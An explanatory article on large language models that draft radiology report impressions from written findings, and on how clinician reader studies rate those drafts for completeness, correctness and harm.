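# LLM-drafted radiology impressions compared with radiologists' own: the errors of meaning clinicians find

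## What is a radiology impression, and how does a language model draft one?

A radiologist, a doctor trained to interpret medical images, writes a report on a scan for the doctor who ordered it. The radiologist records what is visible on the images in the findings section, then explains what the findings mean in a shorter section at the end, called the impression. The impression lists the conclusions in order of importance, often with a diagnosis and advice. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft the impression from the written findings for a radiologist to check, edit and sign. Researchers have been asking clinicians to compare these drafts with impressions written by radiologists.

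The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a format for radiology reports. The report starts with details of the patient and the examination, then gives the relevant clinical information. The body covers the procedure, the findings, anything that limited the examination, an answer to any specific clinical question, and a comparison with earlier scans. The impression comes after the body and should contain a specific diagnosis when possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the findings) when appropriate, and a suggestion of further tests where these would clarify matters. British practice is similar. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), the "conclusion", another name for the impression,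 should be short and actionable, and should answer the referring doctor's question.

### Who reads it

In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026) asked 1,253 French physicians how they used CT and MRI reports. Of these, 81% said they always read the conclusion, while 37.5% said they always read the findings. When asked how much of the report they read, 17.4% said only the conclusion, 31.8% said they also read the findings depending on what was in the conclusion, and 28.5% said the entire report. Kassab and colleagues combine the last two groups to count 60.3% as readers of the whole report. That count is generous, because a doctor who reads the findings only when something in the conclusion prompts it will not look for a nodule that the conclusion omits.

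Of the respondents, 55.7% also copied the radiologist's conclusion word for word into their own records, so a mistake there can remain in the records after the visit. The response rate was only 7.4% and most respondents were under 35, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a smaller survey, found a similar pattern among 59 clinicians, of whom 39.0% concentrated on the impression and 59.3% routinely read everything. In older surveys, over half read only the impression. McCoubrie (2026) writes in *The rules of actionable reporting* that the conclusion is the one section a busy clinician is sure to read, particularly when the report is long.

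### An invented case

The patient and report below are invented. A former smoker of 66 arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness. The doctor there suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, and orders a chest CT, a scan that builds cross-sectional pictures from X-rays. A CT from a year earlier is on file. The radiologist dictates:

> Indication: Sudden breathlessness. Pulmonary embolism?
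>
> Technique: Chest CT with intravenous contrast. Comparison: chest CT 12 months earlier.
>
> Findings: No pulmonary embolism. Spiculated nodule in the right upper lobe, 9 mm, previously 6 mm. Nodule in the left lower lobe, 4 mm, unchanged. Small right pleural effusion.

Contrast is a dye that makes blood vessels stand out. A nodule is a small, roughly round spot of denser tissue, and most small ones are harmless. A spiculated nodule has fine spikes radiating from its edge, which raise suspicion of cancer. The right lung has three natural divisions, called lobes, and the left lung has two. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Its many causes include heart failure, infection and cancer.

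Growth from 6 to 9 mm may sound slight. Volume rises with the cube of the diameter, however, so a round nodule that grew this much has about 3.4 times its old volume (1.5³ ≈ 3.4) and has been doubling roughly every seven months. A sound impression would be:

> 1. Spiculated 9 mm right upper lobe nodule, grown from 6 mm in one year, suspicious for primary lung cancer. Recommend prompt referral to the lung cancer team for PET-CT and consideration of biopsy.
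> 2. No pulmonary embolism.
> 3. Small right pleural effusion, cause not evident on this CT.
> 4. 4 mm left lower lobe nodule, unchanged over one year, probably benign.

"Primary" means the cancer began in the lung rather than spreading there. PET-CT combines a CT with a scan that shows how actively tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, usually a form of sugar. A biopsy removes a tissue sample for laboratory testing.

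### Four steps from findings to impression

To turn the findings into an impression, the radiologist has to select, rank, infer and advise. Selection is easy in the invented case because there are so few findings, though even there the 4 mm nodule is a borderline inclusion. It stays because a reader who knows of two old nodules will want to know which one grew. Selection is harder in longer reports. The findings are 40–70 words long for a chest X-ray and 250–500 for a whole-body PET scan, according to *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*.

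Ranking the findings takes judgment. The order above puts the finding with the gravest consequences first, though many radiologists would begin by answering the emergency doctor's question about an embolism. Either order is defensible, but listing a growing nodule fourth, below a stable one, would not be.

The word "cancer" does not appear in the findings. The radiologist infers it from the nodule's shape and growth, then has to decide how strongly to state it. "Suspicious for" expresses more certainty than "cannot exclude" and less than "diagnostic of". McCoubrie distinguishes honest uncertainty from hedging, which is vagueness that protects the writer, and considers stating uncertainty without hedging one of the hardest parts of the job. The Royal College of Radiologists asks radiologists to explain their doubt or rank the possible diagnoses. Sometimes the radiologist should not infer a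 cause at all. These findings do not establish whether the effusion comes from a cancer, heart failure or something else.

Opinions differ most on how much advice an impression should give, and the right amount depends on who will read it. The Royal College wants specific recommendations and tells radiologists to avoid stock phrases such as "clinical correlation advised". In the research McCoubrie reviews, referring doctors do not follow radiologists' recommendations in 20–50% of cases, and they comply more readily when the wording is unconditional. But specialists often resent firm instructions, and an unnecessary recommendation can send a patient for a needless test.

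The usual technical name for the task, "summarising", is a little misleading. Besides selecting and ranking what is already in the report, writing an impression involves inference and advice, which add new content.

### What the model receives

The name goes back to Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings*, who described their work as the first attempt to generate impressions from findings automatically. They defined the task as follows: given findings *x*, a sequence of words, produce a shorter sequence *y* that best summarises what is clinically significant in *x*. Their neural network, tiny by present standards, wrote *y* one word at a time, and LLMs still work in this way, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the unit. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the input and everything it has written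 so far:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The formula has no separate term for ranking or diagnosis. A model can write "suspicious for primary lung cancer" after "spiculated" and "grown from 6 mm" because similar wording followed similar descriptions in its training text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the answer, and the impression then depends on those steps too.

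A model often needs more than the findings to write a correct impression. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a left ankle X-ray whose findings describe normal bones and joints without naming the side. A model that received only the findings wrote "normal right ankle". Their own model also received the background section, which holds the patient's history and the type of examination, and it got the side right. When they pasted the background in front of the findings, the ROUGE-L score (a measure, here out of 100, of how much of the word sequence two texts share) fell from 45.1 to 44.1, but adding a separate component to read the background raised it to 47.1.

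Later researchers gave their models different inputs. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, supplied the findings, the clinical indication and the imaging protocol. Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, used the type of examination, the clinical history, the comparison section and the findings. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, used only the findings. None of these studies gave the model the earlier reports in full. The model could write that the invented patient's nodule had grown only because the radiologist had dictated "previously 6 mm".

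A radiologist writes an impression while looking at the images, ideally with the patient's records and earlier scans available. The drafting model receives only a few paragraphs of text, without the scan. If the radiologist overlooks a nodule in the right upper lobe, or dictates "left" for "right", the model cannot catch the error by checking the images.

Systems that take images as input perform a different task. In their review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) treat impression drafting as text processing, separate from image-based systems, which join an image-reading component to a language model. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such image-based system, which drafts reports on plain X-rays and mammograms from the images, earlier studies and clinical context. These systems can misread the image, so their error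 rates do not carry over to text-only drafting. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes image-based models that learned from radiologists' reports without the earlier scans behind them, and then wrote comparisons with scans that did not exist. Text-only drafting carries a similar risk, because a model can learn from impressions that rest on knowledge missing from its input.

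### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest way to obtain a draft is to give a general-purpose model, with no special training on radiology reports, instructions and the text of the report. This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no worked examples. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) prints the full prompt that radiologists at University Hospital Bonn used with DeepSeek-R1 in July 2025. The prompt instructs the model to act as an experienced consultant radiologist, answer the question implied by the indication, mention normal findings only where they bear on that question, and leave out measurements already given in the report. It also instructs the model to use its own words, rely "exclusively" on the report text and avoid speculation. These last requirements can conflict, because a diagnosis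 of probable cancer is an inference beyond the text, and the prompt doesn't specify which inferences are sound and which are speculation.

Few-shot prompting adds examples to the prompt. Hu and colleagues placed one or three complete reports, each with its findings and the radiologist's impression, between the instructions and the new findings. The examples give the model a pattern to imitate without changing its internal settings. The researchers tested eight models in January 2024 and a ninth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that October, all on Chinese reports from a cancer hospital. Examples made the drafts more concise and closer to a radiologist's style. Three examples were not always better than one, and with long PET-CT reports the prompt sometimes exceeded a model's input limit. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this problem has largely gone.

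Fine-tuning trains an existing model further by repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights to make the desired output more probable. Serapio and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an openly available model, on 282,525 reports from a San Francisco medical centre, with the rest of each report as input and the radiologist's impression as the desired output. A model trained this way learns patterns that no one wrote into a prompt, such as how long the department's impressions usually are and which findings its radiologists leave out. It also learns the radiologists' bad habits, because the training measures similarity to what they wrote and doesn't separately check whether it was true.

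The method affects the length of the drafts and the number of items in them. Phadke and colleagues compared GPT-4.1, given a detailed zero-shot prompt, with a model from the company Rad AI on 200 CT reports of cancer patients. Rad AI, which employs several of the study's authors, had fine-tuned its model on two to five years of each participating radiologist's own reports. The radiologists' impressions averaged 41 words in about three items. Rad AI's drafts averaged 34 words, also in three items, and GPT-4.1's averaged 75 words in six.

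### Products in use

Rad AI sells its drafting system commercially. Microsoft's *Smart Impression*, part of the dictation program PowerScribe One, drafts the impression and recommendations in the radiologist's own style, on command or automatically. It needs the findings in a separate section before the impression. A hospital can also draft impressions without a specialised product. The Bonn radiologists chose their prompt from a menu in a chat window, and the model ran on the hospital's own server to keep patient data within the hospital. That server now provides a permanent LLM service for the hospital, which has more than 10,000 employees.

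## How do clinicians judge what a drafted impression says?

Researchers test drafts in reader studies, in which clinicians rate, compare or edit a set of reports. The studies differ mainly in what clinicians compare the draft with, which may be the radiologist's original impression, the written findings, another version of the impression, or their own sense of what is fit to sign. That choice largely determines which errors they can find.

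### Study designs

In the simplest design, clinicians compare the draft with the radiologist's original, called the reference impression. The Peking University team that tested nine models on Chinese lung cancer reports used this design. Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist saw the findings, the reference impression and the draft. They knew which text was the radiologist's, but not which model had written the draft or whether its prompt had contained examples. This design shows how far a draft departs from the impression the hospital sent out, but it is a poor guide to which of the two is better.

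A blind comparison is fairer to the model. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen and colleagues (2023) gave five radiologists the same 100 pairs of impressions, one by GPT-4 and one from the original report, in random order and without labels. They standardized capitalization, punctuation and line breaks so that formatting would not reveal which impression the model wrote. For each pair, the radiologists judged on a five-point scale which impression captured the important information more completely, which contained less false information, and which contained less unimportant information. Because these ratings are relative, a pair in which both impressions make the same false statement counts as a tie.

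GPT-4 had no access to earlier scans, so Van Veen and colleagues told the radiologists to disregard phrases that referred to earlier scans or recommended further ones. That was reasonable, but it meant the test left out much of the comparison and advice that referring doctors rely on.

Blinding is also hard to maintain. Phadke and colleagues had four radiologists rate impressions of their own past cases, at least six months after the last scan so that they would remember less of what they had written. The raters were not told the source of any impression, but GPT-4.1's drafts were nearly twice as long as the radiologists', and an experienced reader would probably have noticed the difference.

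The same raters also chose the version they preferred for each case. This choice is quick and resembles a real decision, but it doesn't show why they preferred that version. Only 150 of the 680 ratings included a comment, and half of those comments were about the level of detail. A doctor can prefer the shorter of two impressions without having found an error in the longer one.

Edits show exactly which words a radiologist objected to. Serapio and colleagues showed five chest radiologists 60 CT reports, 40 with the model's impression and 20 with the original radiologist's. The readers rated each impression and could then edit it, while the researchers recorded the time taken and the number of words changed. That number is a weak measure of how serious an objection was, because correcting "left" to "right" changes one word and rewriting a clumsy sentence may change fifteen. Some editing is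 also a matter of taste. The readers changed an average of 5.7 words in impressions that a colleague had already signed, a little under half as many as in the model's drafts.

### What the scales measure

Two studies can both report "correctness" and mean different things by it. The Peking University team defined five scales, each running from 1 to 5:

- Completeness is how fully the draft covers the information in the reference impression.
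- Correctness is how correct the draft's information is compared with the reference.
- Conciseness is how free the draft is of redundant information.
- Verisimilitude is how closely the draft resembles the reference in readability, grammar and writing style.
- Replaceability is whether the draft could take the reference's place.

Sun, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports*, instead defined accuracy by the findings. Three radiologists and two referring doctors rated impressions of 50 chest X-rays on four five-point scales. The scales measured factual consistency (whether the findings support the impression), comprehensiveness (whether the impression has enough information to convey the abnormal findings), harmfulness (its potential to cause physical or psychological harm) and coherence (how well its sentences connect into a whole). Coherence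 is an odd criterion here because the prompt told GPT-4 to write a single line.

The two measures can give different results for the same text. For the invented patient with the growing nodule, a draft might read only "9 mm right upper lobe nodule, previously 6 mm". The findings support every word, so its factual consistency is perfect. But compared with a reference impression that includes "suspicious for primary lung cancer", the draft omits the diagnosis.

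Phadke and colleagues used three-point scales and spelled out what each point meant:

| | 1 (poor) | 2 (fair) | 3 (good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Misses significant information or several critical details | Has most critical information but lacks some useful, non-critical details | Has all critical and pertinent information |
| Correctness | Substantial errors or fabrications that misrepresent the patient's data | Minor errors that do not substantially change the clinical meaning | No errors or fabrications |
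| Conciseness | Excess detail that obscures key information | Some inessential or repeated detail | No unnecessary detail |

These definitions are clearer than a bare 1-to-5 scale, but raters could still disagree about how to apply them. An impression that omits a single critical detail could get a 1 for missing something significant or a 2 for containing "most critical information". The researchers held no training session to settle such cases because they wanted the clinicians' natural views.

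An example from the same study shows how hard the judgment can be. For a patient who had had liver surgery for bile duct cancer, the radiologist's impression had two items: nothing new or growing, and stable changes from the operation. GPT-4.1 listed seven, including kidney calcifications and harmless pouches in the colon wall. It also mentioned stable lung nodules, which the radiologist had left out. A rater could give the radiologist's version a 2 or a 3 for completeness, depending on whether they think stable lung nodules matter in a cancer patient, and competent doctors could disagree about that.

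The next table groups the scales by what they measure. Conciseness could arguably go in either of the first two groups, because enough padding can hide a finding as effectively as omitting it.

| Study | Points | Meaning | Style | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University team | 5 | Completeness, correctness | Conciseness, verisimilitude | Replaceability |
| Sun and colleagues | 5 | Comprehensiveness, factual consistency | Coherence | Harmfulness |
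| Phadke and colleagues | 3 | Completeness, correctness | Conciseness, clarity | Clinical utility, likelihood and extent of harm |
| Serapio and colleagues | 4 | Clinical accuracy | Grammatical accuracy, stylistic quality | None |
| *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* | 3 (utility: 5) | Omissions, factual correctness, recommendations | Additions, clarity and organisation | Utility |

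Another scale in the PET study mixes meaning and style, since it covers both apt interpretation and the avoidance of jargon. The study's utility score rates how much a draft would need to change before clinical use: 5 for no changes, 4 for minor changes, 3 for moderate changes, 2 for significant changes, and 1 for an unusable draft. The researchers counted scores of 3 or higher as clinically acceptable, so 83% of the drafts passed, though only 28% needed no changes. Phadke and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for using thresholds of this kind.

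Impressions with similar overall scores can also have different kinds of faults. In the PET study, three physicians gave drafts written in their own style a mean utility of 4.08, and impressions dictated by their colleagues 4.03. Compared with the physicians' own impressions, the colleagues' scored lower mainly because of unnecessary findings and poor organisation, while the drafts scored lower mainly because of factual errors, weak interpretation and unsound recommendations. A referring doctor can work around poor organisation far more easily than a false statement.

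### Ratings of harm

Some errors, such as naming the wrong side of the body, matter more than a misplaced comma, so several research teams also asked clinicians how much harm an impression might do. Phadke and colleagues asked raters how likely the impression was to harm the patient (low, medium or high) and how bad the harm could be (none; mild or moderate; severe or death).

Van Veen and colleagues selected 27 radiology reports and 44 progress notes (the running notes hospital doctors keep on a patient) in which readers had seen a difference in completeness or correctness between GPT-4's summary and the human expert's. They told doctors that one summary was worse and asked them to rate the likelihood and extent of harm if it were used clinically instead of the better one. In the combined results, the human experts' summaries scored slightly worse than GPT-4's, at 14% against 12% for likelihood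 and 22% against 16% for extent. The calculation counts every case outside the selected group as harmless, so a case in which GPT-4 and the radiologist both missed the same tumour would add nothing to either total.

Both methods come from scales for rating incidents that have already happened. Phadke and colleagues took their criteria from *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, in which Walsh, Harik and colleagues had clinicians rate adverse events such as falls, infections and surgical injuries. Someone rating a draft has no injured patient to examine, so they have to guess whether the referring doctor would have noticed the mistake, whether a later scan would have exposed it, and how much harm the delay would have done.

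Agreement on harm can be poor even for real incidents. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* reports agreement of 0.21 among Korean nurses, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The nurses used a US government harm scale, from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, that also inspired Van Veen and colleagues. Low harm ratings for a set of drafts are therefore only mildly reassuring. Phadke and colleagues, whose harm ratings were low throughout, acknowledge that their method may underestimate rare but serious failures.

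### Dangerous drafts behind a good average

Mean scores can also hide rare failures that a hospital would want to know about. Suppose 200 drafts average 2.85 out of 3 for correctness on the scale in the first table. That mean could come from 30 drafts with a minor inaccuracy or from 15 that substantially misrepresent the patient, with the rest perfect in either case.

In a study by Serapio and colleagues, clinical accuracy averaged 3.56 out of 4 for the model's impressions and 3.75 for the radiologists'. Both groups included impressions that at least one reader scored 1. The researchers listed all of these with the reader's corrections, which give details that the averages leave out.

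Small samples make the problem worse. If reviewers find no dangerous error in *n* drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For the 50 drafts that Sun and colleagues tested, that limit is about 6%. For 200 drafts it is 1.5%, or up to 150 dangerous drafts a month in a department that reports 10,000 scans a month. None of the reader studies described here is large enough to rule out a rate that would alarm a hospital.

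### Raters who cannot see the scan

Serapio and colleagues did not show their raters the CT images. This is common, and it means that "clinical accuracy" measures only agreement with the rest of the report. Neither the model nor a rater who sees only the text can spot a nodule that the radiologist overlooked, so the rater could give full marks to a draft that omits it.

A rater without the images will sometimes penalise the better impression. Suppose a radiologist dictates "left" in the findings by mistake, then correctly writes "right" in the impression. The rater would see an error in the radiologist's impression but not in one from a model that copied "left". Van Veen and colleagues credit GPT-4 with avoiding left-right mistakes that radiologists made. That may well be true, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone which section had the wrong side.

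Researchers who study systems that write reports from images have to show raters the scan, and those who study impressions drafted from text alone could do the same. *MRI2Rep* (2026) had two radiologists score 100 liver MRI reports, 40 written by the system and 60 by radiologists. They had only the images to check the reports against and were not told who had written each one. One accepted 75% of the system's reports and 95% of the radiologists' reports, and the other accepted 70% and 100%. These rates do not apply to impressions drafted from text alone. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, six emergency physicians saw the current and earlier X-rays beside each report. They counted a finding as critical if getting it wrong in the report would change how they managed the patient, and they had to describe any discrepancy that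 led them to mark a report down.

Raters also don't reliably catch the errors that are visible in the text. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 300 reports containing 335 known errors and asked them to find and classify every one. The most experienced, with ten years of practice, found and correctly classified 67%, and the other two 53% and 45%. Some of the shortfall came from misclassifying errors rather than missing them. But these radiologists were only looking for errors, and clinicians who are also scoring style and choosing a favourite may well miss more.

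### Errors in radiologists' own impressions

When clinicians judge drafts against a radiologist's impression, no draft can score better than that impression. Suppose the radiologist had left the pleural effusion out of the invented patient's impression. By the Peking University definition of completeness, a draft that included the effusion could at best match one that omitted it, and a strict rater might lower its score for redundancy. For *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists avoided this limit by marking false findings and omissions in 200 chest X-ray reports, half written by image-reading models and half by radiologists, so either group could score better.

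A study published in 2011 suggests that radiologists' impressions are wrong or incomplete often enough for the ceiling to matter. Researchers used language-processing software to search a year of chest CT reports at an academic hospital for pulmonary nodules, which they treated as a critical finding. The software found a nodule in the findings sections of 3,401 reports but in only 2,162 impressions, 36.4% fewer. Not all of these omissions were mistakes, because radiologists sometimes leave out a tiny, long-stable nodule on purpose. The counts do not distinguish deliberate omissions from accidental ones.

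Proofreading also changes impressions more than findings. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* found that proofreading changed 2.8 words per report in the impression and 1.3 in the findings. In body imaging, the figures were 3.3 and 0.3. The impression is usually the shorter section, so the difference per word is even larger. These counts include changes of wording as well as of meaning.

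The newest figure is much lower than the one from 2011. Wang and colleagues had two senior radiologists check 95,582 reports written at a hospital in Kunming, China, between March and May 2025. A senior colleague had already reviewed each report as part of routine work. The two radiologists confirmed at least one error in 4.6% of the reports. The error categories included findings missing from the impression, diagnoses with no basis in the findings, contradictions between the findings and the impression, and left-right confusion, but also wrong words and misnumbered items.

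The gap between 36.4% and 4.6% probably comes mostly from what each team counted. The software counted every nodule left out of the impression, while the Kunming reviewers decided case by case whether something was wrong. But 4.6% is not a direct measure of the human error rate for impressions. It includes trivial slips, because the researchers did not grade severity, and it excludes anything the original radiologist missed, because the reviewers had no images.

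Van Veen and colleagues counted false information in human and machine summaries by the same rules, which makes for a more direct comparison:

| Type of false information | Human experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of something ambiguous | 9% | 6% |
| Altered fact | 4% | 2% |
| Invention that the source text does not support | 12% | 5% |

These percentages combine results for radiology reports, progress notes and patients' questions, so they are not rates for impressions alone. For one progress note, a doctor in the blind comparison blamed the model for an invented urinary infection that the human expert had written. The 12% is especially hard to interpret for radiology, because a statement that the text does not support may still be true if the radiologist took it from the images or an earlier scan.

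## How do general-purpose models' drafts compare with impressions written by people?

In most published tests, clinicians rated drafts from general-purpose models somewhat below impressions by qualified radiologists. One team found GPT-4o's drafts about as correct as trainees' impressions and more complete. The drafts usually include the important information but tend to be too long and sometimes contain statements that clinicians consider wrong. All the models tested are more than a year old, so these results do not establish how well the models available in December 2026 would do.

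### GPT-4 on chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues published their test of GPT-4 in June 2023, three months after the model's release. One fully qualified radiologist and three residents (doctors training in radiology) dictated reports, including the impressions, on 50 chest X-rays from a public US National Institutes of Health collection. GPT-4 received the findings section of each report with an instruction to write a "new short one-line impression".

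The three radiologists who rated the results found the human impressions more coherent, more comprehensive, more consistent with the findings and less harmful than GPT-4's. The two referring doctors disagreed on coherence and harm, rating GPT-4's impressions better on both. All these differences had P values below 0.001, so chance alone would very rarely produce them, but the text of the paper gives no mean scores to show how large they were.

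The one-line limit put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. A sound impression for the invented patient has four items, and one line has room for perhaps two, the growing nodule and the absence of an embolism. A model that keeps to the limit has to leave out the effusion and the stable nodule, and then loses points for being incomplete. The limit doesn't explain why the raters also objected to unsupported statements and false certainty, since a short impression can avoid both. Sun and colleagues tried only one prompt, so their results don't show how much a better prompt would have helped.

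They also do not say whether the raters knew which impressions GPT-4 had written. Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, pointed out this gap and ran a blind test. A board-certified radiologist wrote reports on 25 X-rays from the same public collection. For each case, GPT-4 wrote one impression from the written findings, one from the X-ray and one from both. Their preprint, *Evaluation of GPT-4 for Chest X-Ray Impression Generation* (2023), gives the prompt, which asked for a short impression of the main findings but did not limit it to one line.

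Four radiologists with 3 to 12 years' experience rated the four versions of each impression in random order, with the X-ray and the findings in front of them. They scored each version on Sun and colleagues' scales and added up the points, for a total between 4 and 20. They also guessed whether a person or an AI model had written each version.

| Impression written by | Mean score (4–20) | Gap to the radiologist | Correct guesses about the source |
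|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 18.47 | – | 87% |
| GPT-4, from the findings | 16.95 | 1.52 | 61% |
| GPT-4, from the findings and the X-ray | 15.54 | 2.93 | 63% |
| GPT-4, from the X-ray alone | 10.97 | 7.50 | 87% |

For drafting from text, the relevant result is in the second row, where the gap of 1.52 points was not statistically significant (P = 0.23). In the preprint, Ziegelmayer and colleagues concluded that the text-based impressions were "not inferior" to the radiologist's. That conclusion is too strong, because a test with 25 cases can easily miss a real difference. To show that drafts are not inferior, researchers have to decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable, then test enough cases to rule out a bigger gap. Ziegelmayer and colleagues set no such limit.

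The Munich result is closer to Sun and colleagues' than the two conclusions suggest, since radiologists in both studies gave the human impressions higher scores. The Munich gap was modest, about 0.4 points on each five-point scale, but might well have been statistically significant in a larger sample.

Adding the X-ray to the written findings lowered GPT-4's score, most likely because the 2023 model was poor at reading images and its misreadings carried over into the impression. When readers identified an image-only draft as AI-written, they cited a factual error as the reason 85% of the time.

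Impressions that readers thought were written by a human averaged 18.11 points, and those they thought were written by AI averaged 13.41. Ziegelmayer and colleagues interpret this as bias against AI. But errors may also explain the gap, since a reader who spots one may both lower the score and guess that AI wrote the impression. Readers guessed "AI" in 13 of the 100 ratings of the radiologist's impressions, and in six of those 13 their reason was an error. A better test of bias would randomly label the same impression "human" or "AI" and compare the scores. Blinding readers is still sensible, because it prevents knowledge of who wrote an impression from affecting its score.

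### Longer reports from a cancer hospital

The Peking University team set a harder task than chest X-rays, using Chinese reports on patients with suspected or confirmed lung cancer, 100 each of chest CT, whole-body PET-CT, and ultrasound of the neck and abdomen. The team tested nine models, but the clinicians rated only the five commercial ones: Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other four were smaller open models. Baichuan almost always produced a usable draft, but the two models trained for medicine, HuatuoGPT and ChatGLM-Med, failed on more than 40% of their PET-CT drafts, for example by repeating text or stopping midway.

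The two thoracic surgeons and the radiologist scored each draft from 1 to 5. The table gives the best average that any model reached with any prompt.

| Scale | CT | PET-CT | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.80 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Correctness | 4.33 | 3.73 | 4.16 |
| Conciseness | 4.49 | 4.13 | 4.21 |
| Verisimilitude (resemblance to the reference impression) | 4.11 | 3.39 | 4.01 |
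| Replaceability | 3.54 | 2.99 | 3.71 |

No single model scored best on every measure. For PET-CT, Claude had the highest completeness score, 4.31, but scored only 3.45 for correctness with the same prompt. Tongyi Qianwen had the highest PET-CT correctness score, and with that prompt it scored 3.87 for completeness.

The drafts were better at including what the radiologist had included (completeness) than at getting it right (correctness). For every type of report, the best correctness score was 0.35 to 0.58 points below the best completeness score. Correctness also scored lower than completeness in 41 of the 43 combinations of model, prompt and report type that the clinicians rated. The researchers underplay this gap when they describe both completeness and correctness as high, and conciseness and verisimilitude as the weak points.

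A draft can easily be complete but wrong. Suppose a model lists all four items for the invented patient but writes "small right pleural effusion due to heart failure", although nothing in the findings supports that cause. An emergency doctor who believed it might start treating the patient for heart failure.

The correctness scores measured drafts against the reference impression, so a draft that reached a different but defensible conclusion could have lost points. The two scales may also differ in strictness, so half a point on one may not equal half a point on the other.

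For every report type, the best score for replaceability was lower than the best scores for the other four measures. The best PET-CT result was 2.99, on a scale where 3 means "neutral". The three raters disagreed widely. One never gave any model an average above 2.97 for any report type, while another gave the best ultrasound drafts 4.56, which is close to full approval. The researchers did not examine whether the surgeons and the radiologist wanted different things from an impression.

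A hospital using these models would also have received worse text than the clinicians rated, because before the rating the researchers removed everything that was not part of the impression, such as disclaimers and explanations. Bard and Claude had produced a lot of these.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the newest of the five models and was tested nine months after the others. It had the best replaceability for ultrasound but the lowest CT correctness whenever the prompt contained examples. The researchers think models optimised for Chinese had an advantage with CT and PET-CT. A newer model therefore does not necessarily score higher on a particular hospital's reports.

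### What worked examples in the prompt change

The Peking University team chose its example reports at random from the hospital's other reports. Averaging the published scores across models shows the effect of adding three examples to the prompt. The PET-CT averages exclude ERNIE Bot because it could not accept the longer prompts.

| Scale | CT: none → three | PET-CT: none → three | Ultrasound: none → three |
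|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.70 → 4.67 | 3.95 → 3.87 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Correctness | 3.96 → 4.15 | 3.48 → 3.50 | 3.71 → 4.03 |
| Conciseness | 2.15 → 3.68 | 2.85 → 3.05 | 2.10 → 3.75 |
| Replaceability | 2.58 → 3.28 | 2.51 → 2.61 | 2.52 → 3.48 |

When the models were given examples, their CT and ultrasound scores rose by more than 1.5 points for conciseness and 0.7 to 1 for replaceability, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for correctness. Part of the gain in correctness may come from length, because a shorter draft contains fewer statements that could be wrong. Without examples, the models had only a general request for a concise and clear impression, which evidently did not convey how short this hospital's impressions were.

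Giving the models examples did little to improve their PET-CT drafts and made some models' drafts worse. With three examples, Tongyi Qianwen's PET-CT drafts became more concise (3.58 to 4.13) but less complete (3.87 to 3.52) and less correct (3.73 to 3.55). A likely explanation is that one patient's PET-CT impression shows the right length but not which of another patient's many findings to keep.

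*Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* (Sorin, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that examples from similar cases help more than random ones. The study used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with reports of CT pulmonary angiography, a scan for pulmonary embolism, from Mayo Clinic hospitals in the United States. For each of 599 test reports, software searched 11,399 others for those with the most similar findings and added three, five or ten of them, with their impressions, to the prompt.

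With matched examples, GPT-4o's average ROUGE-L score, which measures shared wording, rose from 0.26–0.27 to 0.35–0.38, depending on the settings. Fixed random examples raised it less. In one case, the radiologist wrote only that there was no acute embolism and no acute finding. Without examples, GPT-4o listed five items, including harmless calcified spots in the lungs and a normal aorta. With ten matched examples, it reproduced the radiologist's two items word for word.

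This score measures only wording, and Sorin and colleagues don't claim that it measures more. They did not have clinicians compare the drafts with the originals. They also split the data by report instead of by patient, so an earlier report from the same patient could appear as an example, which may have raised the scores slightly.

One radiologist reviewed the 50 GPT-4o drafts with the lowest ROUGE-L scores. The main problem in 37 of them was wrong priorities or redundant detail. Five contained invented findings and three had omissions. These proportions are not error rates for GPT-4o's drafts in general, because the review covered only the drafts least like the original impressions. A draft that used most of the radiologist's words but named the wrong side would have scored well and been left out of the review.

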